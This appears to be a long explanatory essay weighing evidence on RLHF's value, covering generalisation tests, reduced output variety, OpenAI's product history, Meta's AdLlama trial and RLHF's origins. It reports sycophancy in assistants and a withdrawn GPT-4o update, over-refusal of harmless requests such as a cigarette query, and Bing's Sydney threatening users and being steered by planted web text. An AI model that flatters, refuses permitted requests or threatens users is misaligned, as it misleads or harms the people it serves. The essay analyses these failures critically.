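Ordinary tests may understate RLHF's benefit if users' requests differ from the training data. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, tested this with supervised, best-of-16 and PPO versions of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. GPT-4 judged each answer against a reference answer. Including best-of-16 helps show whether any advantage came from the preference comparisons or from reinforcement learning.

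For summarization, the models were trained on Reddit posts and then tested on news articles. Best-of-16 did best on both kinds of text, followed by PPO and then the supervised model. All three did worse on news, by similar amounts, so PPO was better than imitation on unfamiliar text only because it was already better on Reddit posts. The reward model's accuracy fell only from 75.8% on Reddit summaries to 71.6% on news summaries, where people also agreed with each other less.

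For instruction following, Kirk and colleagues tested the models from AlpacaFarm, Dubois and colleagues' comparison of training methods. They used instructions like those in the training data, a mixture from other public collections, and a new set of multi-step requests whose steps often depended on one another. PPO scored highest on all three, ahead of best-of-16. Compared with the instructions that resembled the training data, scores against the reference fell by similar amounts for every method on the public collections, but on the multi-step requests PPO's score fell much less than the supervised model's.

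Here the comparisons and reinforcement learning together gave an advantage in following difficult instructions, which is more useful than a pleasant style. Length may still have contributed, because the PPO models tended to write longer answers and a model that stops early is more likely to miss the last step of a request. In addition, an AI model judged the answers, and the supervised model had learned from one set of machine-written demonstrations.

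*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) found that ordinary supervised training generalized well, even to tasks much harder than those in the training data, when the demonstrations included varied prompts and worked reasoning. The paper responds to claims about reinforcement learning in general, not RLHF specifically, but its results give reason to doubt that the supervised model's large drop on multi-step requests is unavoidable with imitation learning.

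### Loss of variety

Kirk and colleagues also measured how varied the models' summaries were. They drew 16 summaries of each of 500 posts and compared them by number of distinct word sequences, similarity of meaning, and how often sentences from different summaries contradicted or implied one another. On the first two measures, PPO's summaries of the same post were much less varied than the supervised model's. The third measure showed no meaningful difference.

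Some loss of variety is by design, since RLHF moves probability towards responses with high scores. In the earlier example with three responses, two samples from the supervised model would match 38% of the time, compared with 67% after RLHF with β = 0.5. This helps a user who wants one good summary, but hurts someone who wants ten ideas for a story or a developer who plans to select among many samples.

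The formula does not explain all the findings. Strengthening the KL penalty lowered both quality and variety, although it should have kept the model closer to its starting point and preserved more variety. PPO's summaries of different posts were also slightly more alike than the supervised model's, while best-of-16's were about as varied or more varied. Since best-of-16 used the same reward model, that difference probably came from PPO and its training, not from the comparisons alone.

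The evidence covers only summarization. In early tests on instruction following, Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful differences, perhaps because their measures suit short texts and PPO's answers in those tests were longer.

People first blamed RLHF for the loss of variety, which became widely known as "mode collapse", after users noticed in 2022 that OpenAI's text-davinci-002 kept returning to a few responses. Many assumed that OpenAI had trained the model with RLHF, but it had used FeedME, a form of supervised fine-tuning. The behaviour was therefore evidence that supervised training on selected outputs can reduce variety. RLHF may still have contributed indirectly, because text-davinci-002 may have learned the pattern from earlier RLHF models.

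Kirk and colleagues avoided this confusion because they knew how they had trained each summarization model. *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, another controlled study, found that the supervised and reward-based stages affect different kinds of diversity, namely the spread of probability over possible next tokens and the variety of complete responses.

Developers may also be able to recover some variety without giving up quality. In *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), adding a reward for novelty made the outputs of several small models more varied than ordinary RLHF did. These models also scored higher on a general test of conversation graded by GPT-4.

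### Flattery

If people like to hear that they are right, training on their preferences could make a model agree with them too readily. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta for this behaviour in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*.

The assistants praised an argument, poem or mathematical solution more when the user claimed to like it, and criticized it more when the user claimed to dislike it. They often abandoned correct answers after the user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by as much as 27%, although GPT-4 was more resistant than the others. When a user attributed a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants repeated the error in their analysis, even when they could identify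 the real author.

Developers had used human feedback to train all five assistants, so these tests alone could not show whether the feedback was responsible. Sharma and colleagues therefore examined which responses people had preferred in 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's data on helpfulness. They had GPT-4 compare each pair of responses on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs, and used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature affected the person's choice. The model predicted these choices with 71.3% accuracy, about the same as a reward model with 52 billion parameters.

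Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which response people preferred. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be preferred. No single feature changed that probability by more than about six percentage points.

An effect that small can still change a model's behaviour a great deal. A response preferred over another 56% of the time has a score advantage of log(0.56/0.44), or 0.24. With β = 0.1, the RLHF optimum multiplies the odds of the preferred response by e^2.4, or about 11. A model that flattered the user half the time would then do so about 92% of the time. This calculation assumes that the reward model has learned the preference exactly and that the two responses differ in nothing else.

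In practice, the results were less consistent. Two kinds of sycophancy, biased feedback and repeating a user's mistakes, increased while Anthropic trained Claude 2 with reinforcement learning. But Claude 2 was already sycophantic when that stage began, so pretraining or supervised training had probably contributed. When researchers instead used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 responses from an earlier model, sycophancy fell on two of the measures.

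"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" also tested the reward model on 266 common misconceptions. The model chose a persuasive response that agreed with the user over a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction that explained the mistake, but for the hardest misconceptions it chose the sycophantic response 45% of the time. Human judges also preferred the explained corrections overall, but became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. These judges were not the people who held the mistaken beliefs, and they could not look anything up. More comparisons from similar judges would therefore not necessarily remove the problem.

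*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three collections of human preferences and took into account whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the effect's size varied between collections. The largest differences often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate. Some of what earlier studies counted as a preference for flattery may therefore have been a reasonable preference for agreeing with users who were right.

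People can reward flattery even when it harms them. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) reviews experiments in which people trusted and preferred sycophantic responses even when these affected their decisions. It also reviews experiments in which sycophantic help misled people while they solved problems.

Olmo 3 became more sycophantic after DPO, which shows that sycophancy can appear without human comparisons or reinforcement learning. It is better described as a risk of preference training in general, and developers have to test for it wherever the preferences come from.

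### Avoiding bad answers

A commenter under Christiano's essay guessed that RLHF helps modestly with giving good responses and more with avoiding bad ones. A win rate could easily miss such an effect. Suppose a supervised model gives unacceptable answers to 1% of prompts, the RLHF model gives none, and the two are otherwise equal. The RLHF model wins on that 1% of prompts and on half of the rest, for a win rate of 50.5%.

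RLHF could in principle produce this pattern. If the reward model scores a bad response 5β below the alternatives, the optimal policy makes it about 150 times less likely relative to them. A response that started at a probability of 1% would end at about 0.007%, while ordinary answers would hardly change.

But avoiding bad answers can't easily explain why labelers preferred InstructGPT's answers to the supervised model's 73.4% of the time. If that were the only difference, the supervised model would have had to give unacceptable answers to 47% of prompts. RLHF must have improved many ordinary answers too, or at least made them more attractive to the labelers.

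Direct tests of safety also give the guess limited support. In Ivison and colleagues' experiments, the improvement in safety came from supervised training, not from PPO. With InstructGPT, imitation alone produced nearly all the reduction in toxicity when the prompt asked for polite text. These tests mostly use known kinds of harmful request, for which a developer can write demonstrations in advance, so they are weaker evidence of how models respond to users who try many unusual prompts until one works.

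GPT-4 complied with requests for forbidden content 82% less often than GPT-3.5 did. On a standard test, it produced toxic text in 0.73% of cases, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5. These figures do not measure what RLHF added, because GPT-3.5 was built on a weaker pretrained model and had also been tuned.

OpenAI also reported that after ordinary RLHF, its models could still give advice on committing crimes and sometimes refused harmless requests. It attributed such faults partly to incomplete instructions for the labellers. To correct them, it gave GPT-4 a written rubric and had it classify each response, for instance as a refusal in the desired style, an evasive refusal, forbidden content or a safe answer. These classifications supplied an extra reward during reinforcement learning, which could favour refusing or answering, depending on the prompt.

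An early version of GPT-4 refused to tell a user where to find cheap cigarettes, on the grounds that they were an illegal or harmful product. The later version warned about smoking and then suggested places to buy them. Reinforcement learning helped make that correction, but part of the training signal came from a rule OpenAI had written, not from people comparing two answers.

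## Evidence from deployed products

Exams and blind comparisons can show that one model's answers are better, but not whether customers will pay more for them or whether a company will risk releasing the model. OpenAI's product history offers some evidence on both questions, although the company usually changed several things at once. Meta ran a randomised trial that partly avoids this problem, but it rewarded its model for clicks rather than labelers' approval.

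### What OpenAI's customers were using

In January 2022 OpenAI made InstructGPT the default language model in its API, the paid service that lets other companies' programs send prompts to a model. OpenAI described this as the first time it had applied its alignment research to a product. Earlier versions had been in beta testing for more than a year. The January 2021 version had learned from demonstrations alone, and its users supplied many of the prompts for InstructGPT's training.

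OpenAI later published an index of its models for researchers. The table follows that index and the family tree drawn from it in *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023).

| Model | Built on | Tuning |
|---|---|---|
| davinci (GPT-3) | – | None |
| text-davinci-001 | davinci | FeedME |
| code-davinci-002 | A descendant of GPT-3, trained on text and code | None |
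| text-davinci-002 | code-davinci-002 | FeedME |
| text-davinci-003 | text-davinci-002 | PPO against a reward model |

The last three belong to a series that OpenAI called GPT-3.5, a name it had not used publicly before the index appeared. Customers who moved from text-davinci-001 to text-davinci-002 therefore did not know that the underlying pretrained model had changed.

When OpenAI released text-davinci-003 on 28 November 2022, it had been offering instruction-following models for about 22 months, and none of the main earlier ones in its index had been trained with PPO in the final stage. This supports Christiano's view that RLHF had made little difference to revenue. OpenAI already had a PPO model that labelers preferred to a supervised one 73% of the time, but it still chose to sell models tuned by supervised learning. FeedME may have worked about as well by then, or been easier to apply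 to a new pretrained model.

RLHF could still have contributed to these products indirectly. FeedME used model outputs as training data, and OpenAI has not said whether any of the models that produced them had been trained with PPO.

Most outsiders did not know any of this in 2022. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a correction posted to LessWrong, says its author discussed text-davinci-002's odd behaviour "due to RLHF" with dozens of people over several months without anyone objecting. A later post, *OpenAI lied about SFT vs RLHF*, accuses the company of deceiving its readers. One commenter disagreed, saying OpenAI had not explicitly claimed that text-davinci-002 was the model in the InstructGPT paper, but conceded that the mistake was easy to make and that the company did little to correct it. The poster replied that nobody seemed to have read the announcement correctly in the ten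 months before the index came out.

The charge of lying is too strong, because OpenAI's announcement had a footnote about a slightly different training method. But OpenAI did not name the method in the footnote or mention that it left out reinforcement learning, and the main text went straight from describing RLHF to announcing that "these InstructGPT models" were now the default. Any 2022 claim about how RLHF affected OpenAI's products therefore needs checking against the model its author used.

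### text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003

Comparing the two models seems to be a way to test PPO, since OpenAI built the second as an improvement on the first. Ye and colleagues compared them, along with four other OpenAI models, on 21 datasets covering nine kinds of language-understanding task. The tasks included finding answers in a passage, labelling parts of speech and deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing.

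Text-davinci-003 performed about as well as text-davinci-002 on most tasks. Ye and colleagues report that it was worse at classifying the sentiment of reviews and at matching sentences by meaning. However, they also list it as the best model at matching sentences when the prompt contained no examples. They concluded that RLHF makes responses more human-like but adds little knowledge that helps a model solve such tasks.

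One task was to judge a reviewer's opinion of a particular laptop feature. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over three prompts. Gpt-3.5-turbo is the version of ChatGPT's model that OpenAI sold to developers.

| Examples in the prompt | code-davinci-002 | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 | gpt-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.9 | 86.4 | 83.8 | 85.6 |
| One | 96.3 | 86.1 | 85.8 | 89.0 |
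| Three | 97.0 | 85.4 | 85.9 | 90.8 |

The untuned model did best in every row. The researchers tested it on only 100 reviews, compared with 331 for the others. But with three examples, it led text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 by about 11 points, a gap too large to attribute to the smaller sample. Neither FeedME nor PPO made the model better at this task, which it could already do when the prompt was clear.

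Ye and colleagues also changed the reviews to reverse the opinion of the feature in question. With no examples in the prompt, text-davinci-002 judged 56.7% of the altered reviews correctly and text-davinci-003 only 47.0%. With three examples, text-davinci-003 scored 59.1% and text-davinci-002 scored 56.7%. The newer model's weakness therefore seems to come partly from how it interpreted the request when the prompt had no examples.

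Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* reports a more favourable comparison. Scale supplied the human feedback for text-davinci-003 and was advertising its own testing software, so it had an interest in showing an improvement, but its results were mixed. With four examples in the prompt, text-davinci-003 correctly classified 87.2% of 250 Yelp reviews, compared with 91.6% for text-davinci-002. Chance could explain the difference of 11 reviews.

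Without examples, the result reversed, and text-davinci-003's accuracy was more than 30% higher than text-davinci-002's. This was about as high as text-davinci-002 had reached with four examples. Scale also asked each model to explain its classifications. Its workers preferred text-davinci-003's explanation in about 75 of 100 cases, even though only text-davinci-002 had received an example.

Scale's finding seems to conflict with Ye and colleagues' results on laptop reviews, where text-davinci-003 did no better without examples. The choice of prompts may explain much of the difference. Ye and colleagues collected many prompts and kept the three that performed best on each dataset. This fairly measures what a model can do, but it hides the advantage of a model that works well with ordinary prompts. A customer who gives up after one failed prompt would notice that advantage immediately.

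The clearest gains were in writing. When asked for a short rhyming poem about winter in New York, text-davinci-003 wrote one that rhymed, while text-davinci-002's poem mostly did not. The newer model also came closer to iambic pentameter when asked for it. Scale chose which examples to show, so they don't establish how often each model succeeds.

Text-davinci-003 was also much wordier than text-davinci-002. In Scale AI's test on the opening paragraphs of 60 Wikipedia articles, its summaries were about 65% longer. When asked for a single sentence, it averaged 42 words, compared with 23 for text-davinci-002, and its shortest summary was 32 words. Scale thought the added information was usually useful, but recommended the older model to customers who wanted short answers. Singhal and colleagues also found that outputs got longer when they trained small models with PPO.

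### What else changed between the two models

PPO may not have been the only difference. According to OpenAI's index, the company generally trained its models on the best datasets available at the time, so even two models trained by the same method might have learned from different data. OpenAI could have trained text-davinci-003, the later model, on newer demonstrations and comparisons. Commenters on LessWrong also wondered whether it had extra pretraining.

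Any extra data would probably make PPO look more useful than it was, while RLHF outputs among FeedME's training examples would make PPO look less useful. The sizes of these effects are unknown, so the overall error could go in either direction.

OpenAI used FeedME for both text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002, but replaced GPT-3 with a newer pretrained model for the second. Ye and colleagues found that text-davinci-001 was the weakest of the tuned models on most tasks, and that the later change to PPO left most results about the same. On these tests, a better pretrained model seems to have mattered more than PPO, as Christiano argued. The tests do not cover the improvements that OpenAI advertised in text-davinci-003, which were better writing, longer answers and the ability to handle more complex instructions.

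### Why ChatGPT succeeded

ChatGPT came out two days after text-davinci-003. UBS analysts estimated that ChatGPT reached 100 million monthly users in January 2023, making it the fastest-growing consumer application they knew of. Habryka cited this figure as evidence for RLHF's importance.

Besides RLHF, ChatGPT differed from GPT-3 in four ways. It was free, people could use it on a website without writing code, OpenAI had trained it on dialogue, and its pretrained model was better. A Microsoft employee confirmed that the pretrained model was better in reply to *Is text-davinci-003 GPT 3.0 and different from ChatGPT, GPT-3.5?* (Machida, 2023), a question on a Microsoft help forum. OpenAI had fine-tuned ChatGPT from a GPT-3.5 model that finished training in early 2022.

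OpenAI's announcement of ChatGPT said that the company had trained it using both new demonstrations and RLHF. The methods were the same as for InstructGPT, with small changes to how OpenAI collected data. Trainers first wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant. OpenAI used these for supervised training, then collected comparisons and applied PPO.

Sorting the products by how OpenAI tuned them and how people reached them shows which comparison is missing.

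| | Paid access for developers | Free chat website |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised tuning only | text-davinci-002 | No OpenAI product |
| Supervised tuning and PPO | text-davinci-003 | ChatGPT |

Text-davinci-003 had a GPT-3.5 base and was trained with PPO, but it caused far less excitement than ChatGPT. PPO alone was therefore not enough to produce ChatGPT's success. The free website and the dialogue training must account for much of the difference in public reception. But since both models were trained with PPO, comparing them cannot show whether a free chatbot could have succeeded without it.

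Only a product in the empty cell could settle that, and Christiano and Habryka disagreed about how well such a product would have done. Habryka expected a supervised chatbot to be harder to build, because a developer would struggle to write demonstrations that controlled its behaviour precisely, and especially that kept it from saying controversial things. He considered this the biggest problem with earlier chatbots. Christiano thought the biggest problem was that their underlying models were far weaker than GPT-3.5.

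Of the other commenters on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one thought the excitement about ChatGPT came mainly from its free and convenient interface, and guessed that a model built from imitation and clever prompts would have impressed a journalist or investor just as much. Another had found dialogues with text-davinci-002 poor and noticed on ChatGPT's first day that it was much better, though he allowed that he might have prompted the older model badly. A third, who had found the two interfaces about equally convenient, pointed to ChatGPT's ability to keep track of a long conversation. That ability could come from RLHF, from dialogue data or from the amount of text the product fed to the model.

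A chat window does require a model that responds sensibly to whatever people type. Ye and colleagues found that GPT-3 often produced an answer when a prompt ended with the word "Answer". When they removed that word, the share of usable answers fell steeply on most of the datasets they tried. Plain GPT-3 would therefore have disappointed many visitors to a free website. But text-davinci-002 could already follow instructions without PPO, so this is a reason to tune the model in some way, not to use PPO specifically.

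The causes may also have depended on one another, which makes it hard to divide the credit among them. Suppose ChatGPT drew 100 million users, the same website with a supervised model would have drawn 60 million, and the RLHF model without the website would have drawn 1 million (the last two numbers are invented). There would then have been 40 million fewer users without RLHF and 99 million fewer without the website. Those losses add up to more than the total, so "most of the success came from the interface" and "RLHF made a large difference" could both be true.

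### Bing's "Sydney"

A candidate for the empty cell is the chatbot that Microsoft released to some users of its search engine, Bing, in February 2023. The chatbot sometimes called itself Sydney, its internal code name. In long conversations it could become hostile, threaten users or declare its love for them, and Microsoft soon limited conversation length.

The pseudonymous writer Gwern conjectured that Microsoft had used supervised training instead of OpenAI's RLHF procedure. Habryka, arguing with Christiano, wrote that if Gwern was right, Microsoft had spent a few months on the next-best method after RLHF and ended up with a product that was not economically viable. The gap between ChatGPT and Sydney would then show how much RLHF was worth.

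This argument has several weak points. The account of Sydney's training was a guess, and the two chatbots also differed in other ways. Microsoft confirmed in March 2023 that Bing was using GPT-4, so Sydney had a different pretrained model from ChatGPT. Sydney also read web pages while answering, and some users put text on the web to steer its behaviour. ChatGPT did not search the web at the time, so it could not be manipulated in this way.

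Another commenter accepted the guess but thought Microsoft had done the training badly. He pointed out that Sydney often repeated itself, while text-davinci-002 and the early 2022 version of Google's LaMDA did not, though neither had been trained with PPO. On this view, Sydney was a poor example of imitation learning, and Microsoft could have fixed it with better data. Habryka found this plausible but remained sceptical. He offered to bet that if Microsoft tried to fix Sydney with more supervised training and no RLHF, Sydney would still make much worse errors than ChatGPT.

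LaMDA and text-davinci-002 show that supervised training does not necessarily produce Sydney's repetition. They are less useful as evidence about hostile behaviour, because neither had faced a large public trying to provoke it and post the results online. ChatGPT had, and Habryka noted that users of the forum 4chan had been testing it for some time with much less disastrous results.

Habryka's argument does identify a real gap in the benchmark evidence. One reply in the same discussion made the point that a small difference in accuracy between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 may say little about how profitable each would be once people start to abuse it. The arithmetic supports this. If a model gives a disastrous answer to one prompt in a thousand, a test with 250 prompts has only a 22% chance of catching it even once:

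1 − 0.999^250 = 0.22

If one answer in a thousand is disastrous, a tester would need about 3,000 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing one. A chatbot that answers a million prompts a day would give a thousand such answers daily, and one is enough for a news story. Tests such as Scale's could therefore miss a difference in the rate of disastrous answers that decides whether a large company keeps a product running.

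Sydney is best treated as evidence that a capable model with inadequate tuning can embarrass a large company within days. It does not establish that the model failed for lack of RLHF. Even if Microsoft had used only imitation learning, one failure would show only that the method can go wrong.

### AdLlama: a randomised trial

An A/B test gives randomly chosen groups of customers different versions of a product, so other differences between the groups should average out. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues report such a test of reinforcement learning at Meta, where they worked.

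The product was Text Generation, a tool for advertisers on Facebook. The advertiser writes a text, such as an invitation to visit a bookshop, and a language model suggests variations. The advertiser can use, edit or ignore them, and may submit up to five versions of an ad. Meta's delivery system then shows users the versions that perform best.

Meta launched the tool in November 2023 with a model trained by imitation. Meta started from the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 Chat and trained it on ads that a larger model had rewritten according to instructions such as "paraphrase and shorten" or "pose as a question". A second version, used in the trial, was also trained on ads rewritten by human contractors.

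To train the new model, AdLlama, the researchers kept the usual RLHF procedure but replaced the labelers' judgments with records of how ads had performed. Before Text Generation existed, many advertisers had written several texts by hand for the same ad. The image, title and target audience stayed the same, so a difference in clicks could reasonably be attributed to the text. In each pair of texts, the researchers treated the one with the higher click-through rate (the share of views that led to a click) as the preferred response. They trained a reward model on about 7 million of these pairs, with the same pairwise loss that Ouyang and colleagues used for InstructGPT.

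The reward model then supplied the score for PPO, with this objective:

E[ r(x, y) − β D_KL( p_θ ‖ p_ref ) − α × length(y) ]

The first two terms are the usual reward and the penalty for moving away from the starting model, p_ref. The third subtracts α for every token, because without it PPO made the ads too long.

The reward model was weak. It picked the more successful text in about 57% of pairs it had not seen, where guessing would get 50%. Noise in the records is one likely reason. A text needed at least 2,000 views to be included. At a click-through rate of 3.1%, 2,000 views bring about 62 clicks, and the rate's standard error is

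√(0.031 × 0.969 / 2,000) = 0.0039

or about 12% of the rate itself. For the difference between two such texts it is about 18%. If one text is really 5% better than another, chance will often make it look worse. The researchers also tried predicting each text's click-through rate directly, but that model was less good at putting similar texts in order.

Over-optimization occurred here, as it had in the laboratory. After a certain number of steps, the ads became repetitive or irrelevant even though PPO kept raising the reward model's score. To choose which version of the model to keep, the researchers used a second reward model, trained on separate data, and a small number of human preferences.

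### The results of the trial

The trial ran from 16 February to 25 April 2024 and included 34,849 advertisers in the United States. Meta gave the imitation model to 17,632 of them and AdLlama to the other 17,217. The two groups had similar budgets, industries and past click-through rates. Together they created about 640,000 ad versions.

Advertisers with AdLlama had a click-through rate 6.7% higher than those with the imitation model. This is a relative increase, from roughly 3.1% to 3.3%, or about 2,000 extra clicks per million views. The rate covered all the ads of the relevant type that an advertiser created during the trial, including any that used none of the model's suggestions, so the effect on the ads that did use them could have been larger.

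Jiang and colleagues estimated the increase with a regression that adjusted for each advertiser's earlier click-through rate and other characteristics. The coefficient was 0.0651 on a logarithmic scale (standard error 0.0299, p = 0.03), which gives a 95% range from about 0.7% to 13%. The result is statistically significant, but the true benefit could be close to zero or twice the reported figure.

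Dividing each group's total clicks by its total views gives a click-through rate of 3.04% for the imitation model and 3.44% for AdLlama, an increase of 13%. Adjusting for advertisers' characteristics roughly halves that increase. Large advertisers dominate the totals for clicks and views, so a few with unusually popular ads could have raised AdLlama's figure. The adjusted estimate is therefore safer, though the researchers found a positive effect with every statistical model they tried.

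Advertisers with AdLlama also created an average of 19.9 versions of their ads during the trial, 18.5% more than the other group's 16.8. The number of separate ads did not change. Advertisers apparently liked AdLlama's suggestions better and used more of them for each ad.

More versions could raise the click-through rate by giving Meta's delivery system more texts to choose from, but this effect is probably small. Suppose the click-through rates of an advertiser's texts follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10% of the average, and the system always finds the best text. The best of four texts would be about 10.3% above the average, and the best of five about 11.6%. Going from four texts to five would therefore raise the click-through rate by only a little over 1%.

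### What AdLlama was compared with

The trial cleanly estimates the effect of replacing one product with the other. But the two models differed in their data as well as their training method. AdLlama learned from millions of records of what people had clicked on, while the imitation model learned from examples that somebody had considered well written. The gain could have come mostly from the click data rather than the training method.

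Two more groups of advertisers would have helped separate the causes. One could have received suggestions from a model trained by supervised learning on the more successful text in each pair. The other could have received the best of several suggestions from the imitation model, as chosen by the reward model. In the laboratory, this kind of selection often produced much of PPO's gain or more. Without such groups, the trial cannot show how much reinforcement learning added beyond other ways of using the same records.

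AdLlama also falls outside the narrow definition of RLHF, which requires comparisons made by people who judge responses. Its reward came from ad performance. A click expresses someone's interest, but the person who clicks is not trying to assess the text. Jiang and colleagues describe their method as an extension of RLHF that lies between it and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

Both models also started from Llama 2 Chat, which Meta had already trained with RLHF to be a general assistant. The "imitation model" had therefore been through RLHF before its imitation training. The trial shows what a further round of reinforcement learning added for one specific task, but not how a model without any preference training would have performed.

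Even so, the trial is evidence on the commercial side of Christiano's claim. Meta could launch a usable product with imitation for the new task, which suggests that this further reinforcement learning was not necessary to enter the market. The new model then improved a figure that advertisers care about. An improvement of a few percent can be worth a great deal on a platform of Facebook's size, even if no user would notice the difference between two individual ads.

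The researchers note that AdLlama's reward did not measure whether a text was original, followed an advertiser's instructions about tone or was likely to be chosen by the advertiser. Clicks are also only a proxy for purchases, which are too rare to provide a reliable signal. AdLlama learned from old records in a single round, without publishing new ads and learning from their results, so the trial may understate what repeated rounds could achieve.

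### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

A live test can also favour the wrong model. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, agreed with their doubts and encouraged them when they were angry or about to do something rash. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

Before the update's release, OpenAI's routine tests mostly looked good, and the small group of users who received it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's manner was slightly off. The tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model did not include a specific one for sycophancy, and the company gave the positive results more weight than the testers' concerns.

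Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. It concluded that the changes together had probably weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The episode is evidence that reinforcement learning can noticeably change how a deployed model behaves, for better or worse depending on the reward.

The A/B test could not correct the mistake because it relied on the same kind of approval as the new reward. Someone who enjoys a compliment may give the answer a thumbs-up and come back the next day, so both measures improve while the advice gets worse. AdLlama's trial has a milder version of the same weakness, because the model was trained to attract clicks and then judged by them, with no check on whether people were glad they had clicked.

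## Whether the method would have been developed anyway

Even if RLHF greatly improved language models, its early developers may have changed little in the long run. That depends on how soon someone else would have developed it, or something equally good, if OpenAI's researchers had not. Since nobody can observe this directly, the best evidence is who else was pursuing the idea, how quickly other companies adopted it, and whether they learned it from OpenAI.

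### Research outside OpenAI

The main ideas are older than OpenAI. The RLHF Book's lecture slides, *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, begin their history of the method with TAMER, which Bradley Knox and Peter Stone published in 2008. A person watched a program play Tetris and scored its actions. The program learned to predict these scores and chose the actions with the highest predicted scores. TAMER therefore had a reward model trained on human judgements, although people scored single actions rather than comparing longer attempts.

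Around 2011 and 2012, several university groups developed preference-based reinforcement learning, which trains a system using only judgments of which of two attempts is better. They worked on small problems, often with a program simulating human choices. Christiano's 2017 project at OpenAI applied the idea to large neural networks and used comparisons by real people.

Other researchers were already applying human feedback to text. In July 2017, a few weeks after OpenAI's paper on robots and Atari games, Khanh Nguyen and colleagues at the University of Maryland published a reinforcement learning method for improving translation systems from users' quick ratings, which they tested with simulated ratings. In 2018, Julia Kreutzer and colleagues at Heidelberg University trained a reward model on people's ratings of 800 translations. Reinforcement learning with that model raised the translation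 system's score on BLEU, a measure of word overlap with human translations, by more than one point. The Heidelberg group also collected comparisons between translations but found ratings easier to learn from.

Two projects from 2019 came closer to what OpenAI later did. Florian Böhm and colleagues, mostly at the Technical University of Darmstadt, trained a reward model on human ratings of 2,500 summaries. They then used it to train a summarization system with reinforcement learning, and people rated that system's summaries above those from supervised systems. Natasha Jaques and colleagues at MIT trained dialogue models on signs that people had enjoyed a conversation, such as positive sentiment in their replies. They penalized KL divergence from a pretrained model, as OpenAI later did when training InstructGPT.

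The slides describe a 2019 paper by Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI as the first use of RLHF on language models. That is fair if "language model" means a general pretrained model such as GPT-2. If the term includes any neural network that writes text, the Heidelberg translation system came first.

Between them, the university groups had a learned reward, reinforcement learning and a penalty for drifting. Some of them may have borrowed from OpenAI's 2017 paper, but the Maryland group probably didn't, because its paper appeared so soon afterwards. Their work makes it very likely that the idea would have been developed without OpenAI. But it doesn't show that anyone else would have paid dozens of labelers and applied the idea to a general-purpose model with 175 billion parameters.

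### OpenAI's work from 2015 to 2021

Christiano gives his own history in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He first wrote about the approach in 2015. He thought the simplest plausible way to make AI systems do what people want was to have people evaluate a system's actions and train it to act in ways they rate highly. He expected this to run into serious difficulties and wanted to study them. But before 2017, most machine learning researchers he spoke to thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they had little interest in what might go wrong with it.

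Christiano joined OpenAI full-time in 2017. He considered using simulated feedback for the first project, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that real human feedback would be more convincing. The project was surprisingly successful. That year Alec Radford, a colleague who worked on language models, helped him build a prototype for text. It used LSTMs, an older type of neural network, and the results were not promising enough to justify scaling it up.

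Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI in mid-2017 and in 2018 started a larger team to fine-tune language models. The team completed its first RLHF project in 2019, after building much of the necessary software. Christiano had hoped to finish a version for language models in the first half of 2018, and says his schedule was about 2.5 times too optimistic. When Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over the team, which produced the summarization study of 2020. The results seemed ready for production, and some of the team began applying them to OpenAI's products. Ryan Lowe eventually led that effort, which became InstructGPT. Christiano left at the start of 2021.

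The scepticism before 2017 suggests that the idea was neglected and someone had to show it could work. But the failed prototype suggests that even a determined team could do little with it on text until better language models were available. Once they were, the method became easier for everyone, including people who had ignored it.

### Adoption by other companies

Habryka argued that no capabilities-focused laboratory other than OpenAI had its own RLHF pipeline before ChatGPT, except Anthropic. He thought Anthropic shouldn't count because many of its staff had come from OpenAI. Amodei, Christiano's former manager, was one of Anthropic's founders. Anthropic published its own RLHF assistant in April 2022.

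DeepMind also used reinforcement learning against a reward model, for GopherCite, published in March 2022, and Sparrow, published that September. This shows that a second large company was willing to fund the work. But Habryka had asked for examples of RLHF teams that were not "directly downstream" of Christiano's involvement, and DeepMind doesn't meet that condition because Irving, who had started OpenAI's language-model team, worked on both projects.

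Google's LaMDA is more useful as an independent case, because Google did not have Christiano's team. By January 2022 Google was using human ratings to filter and rank the model's responses, without reinforcement learning. The company had decided that human judgements were worth paying for, but not that reinforcement learning was the best way to use them. This fits Christiano's view that developers who didn't use RLHF would find a cruder substitute.

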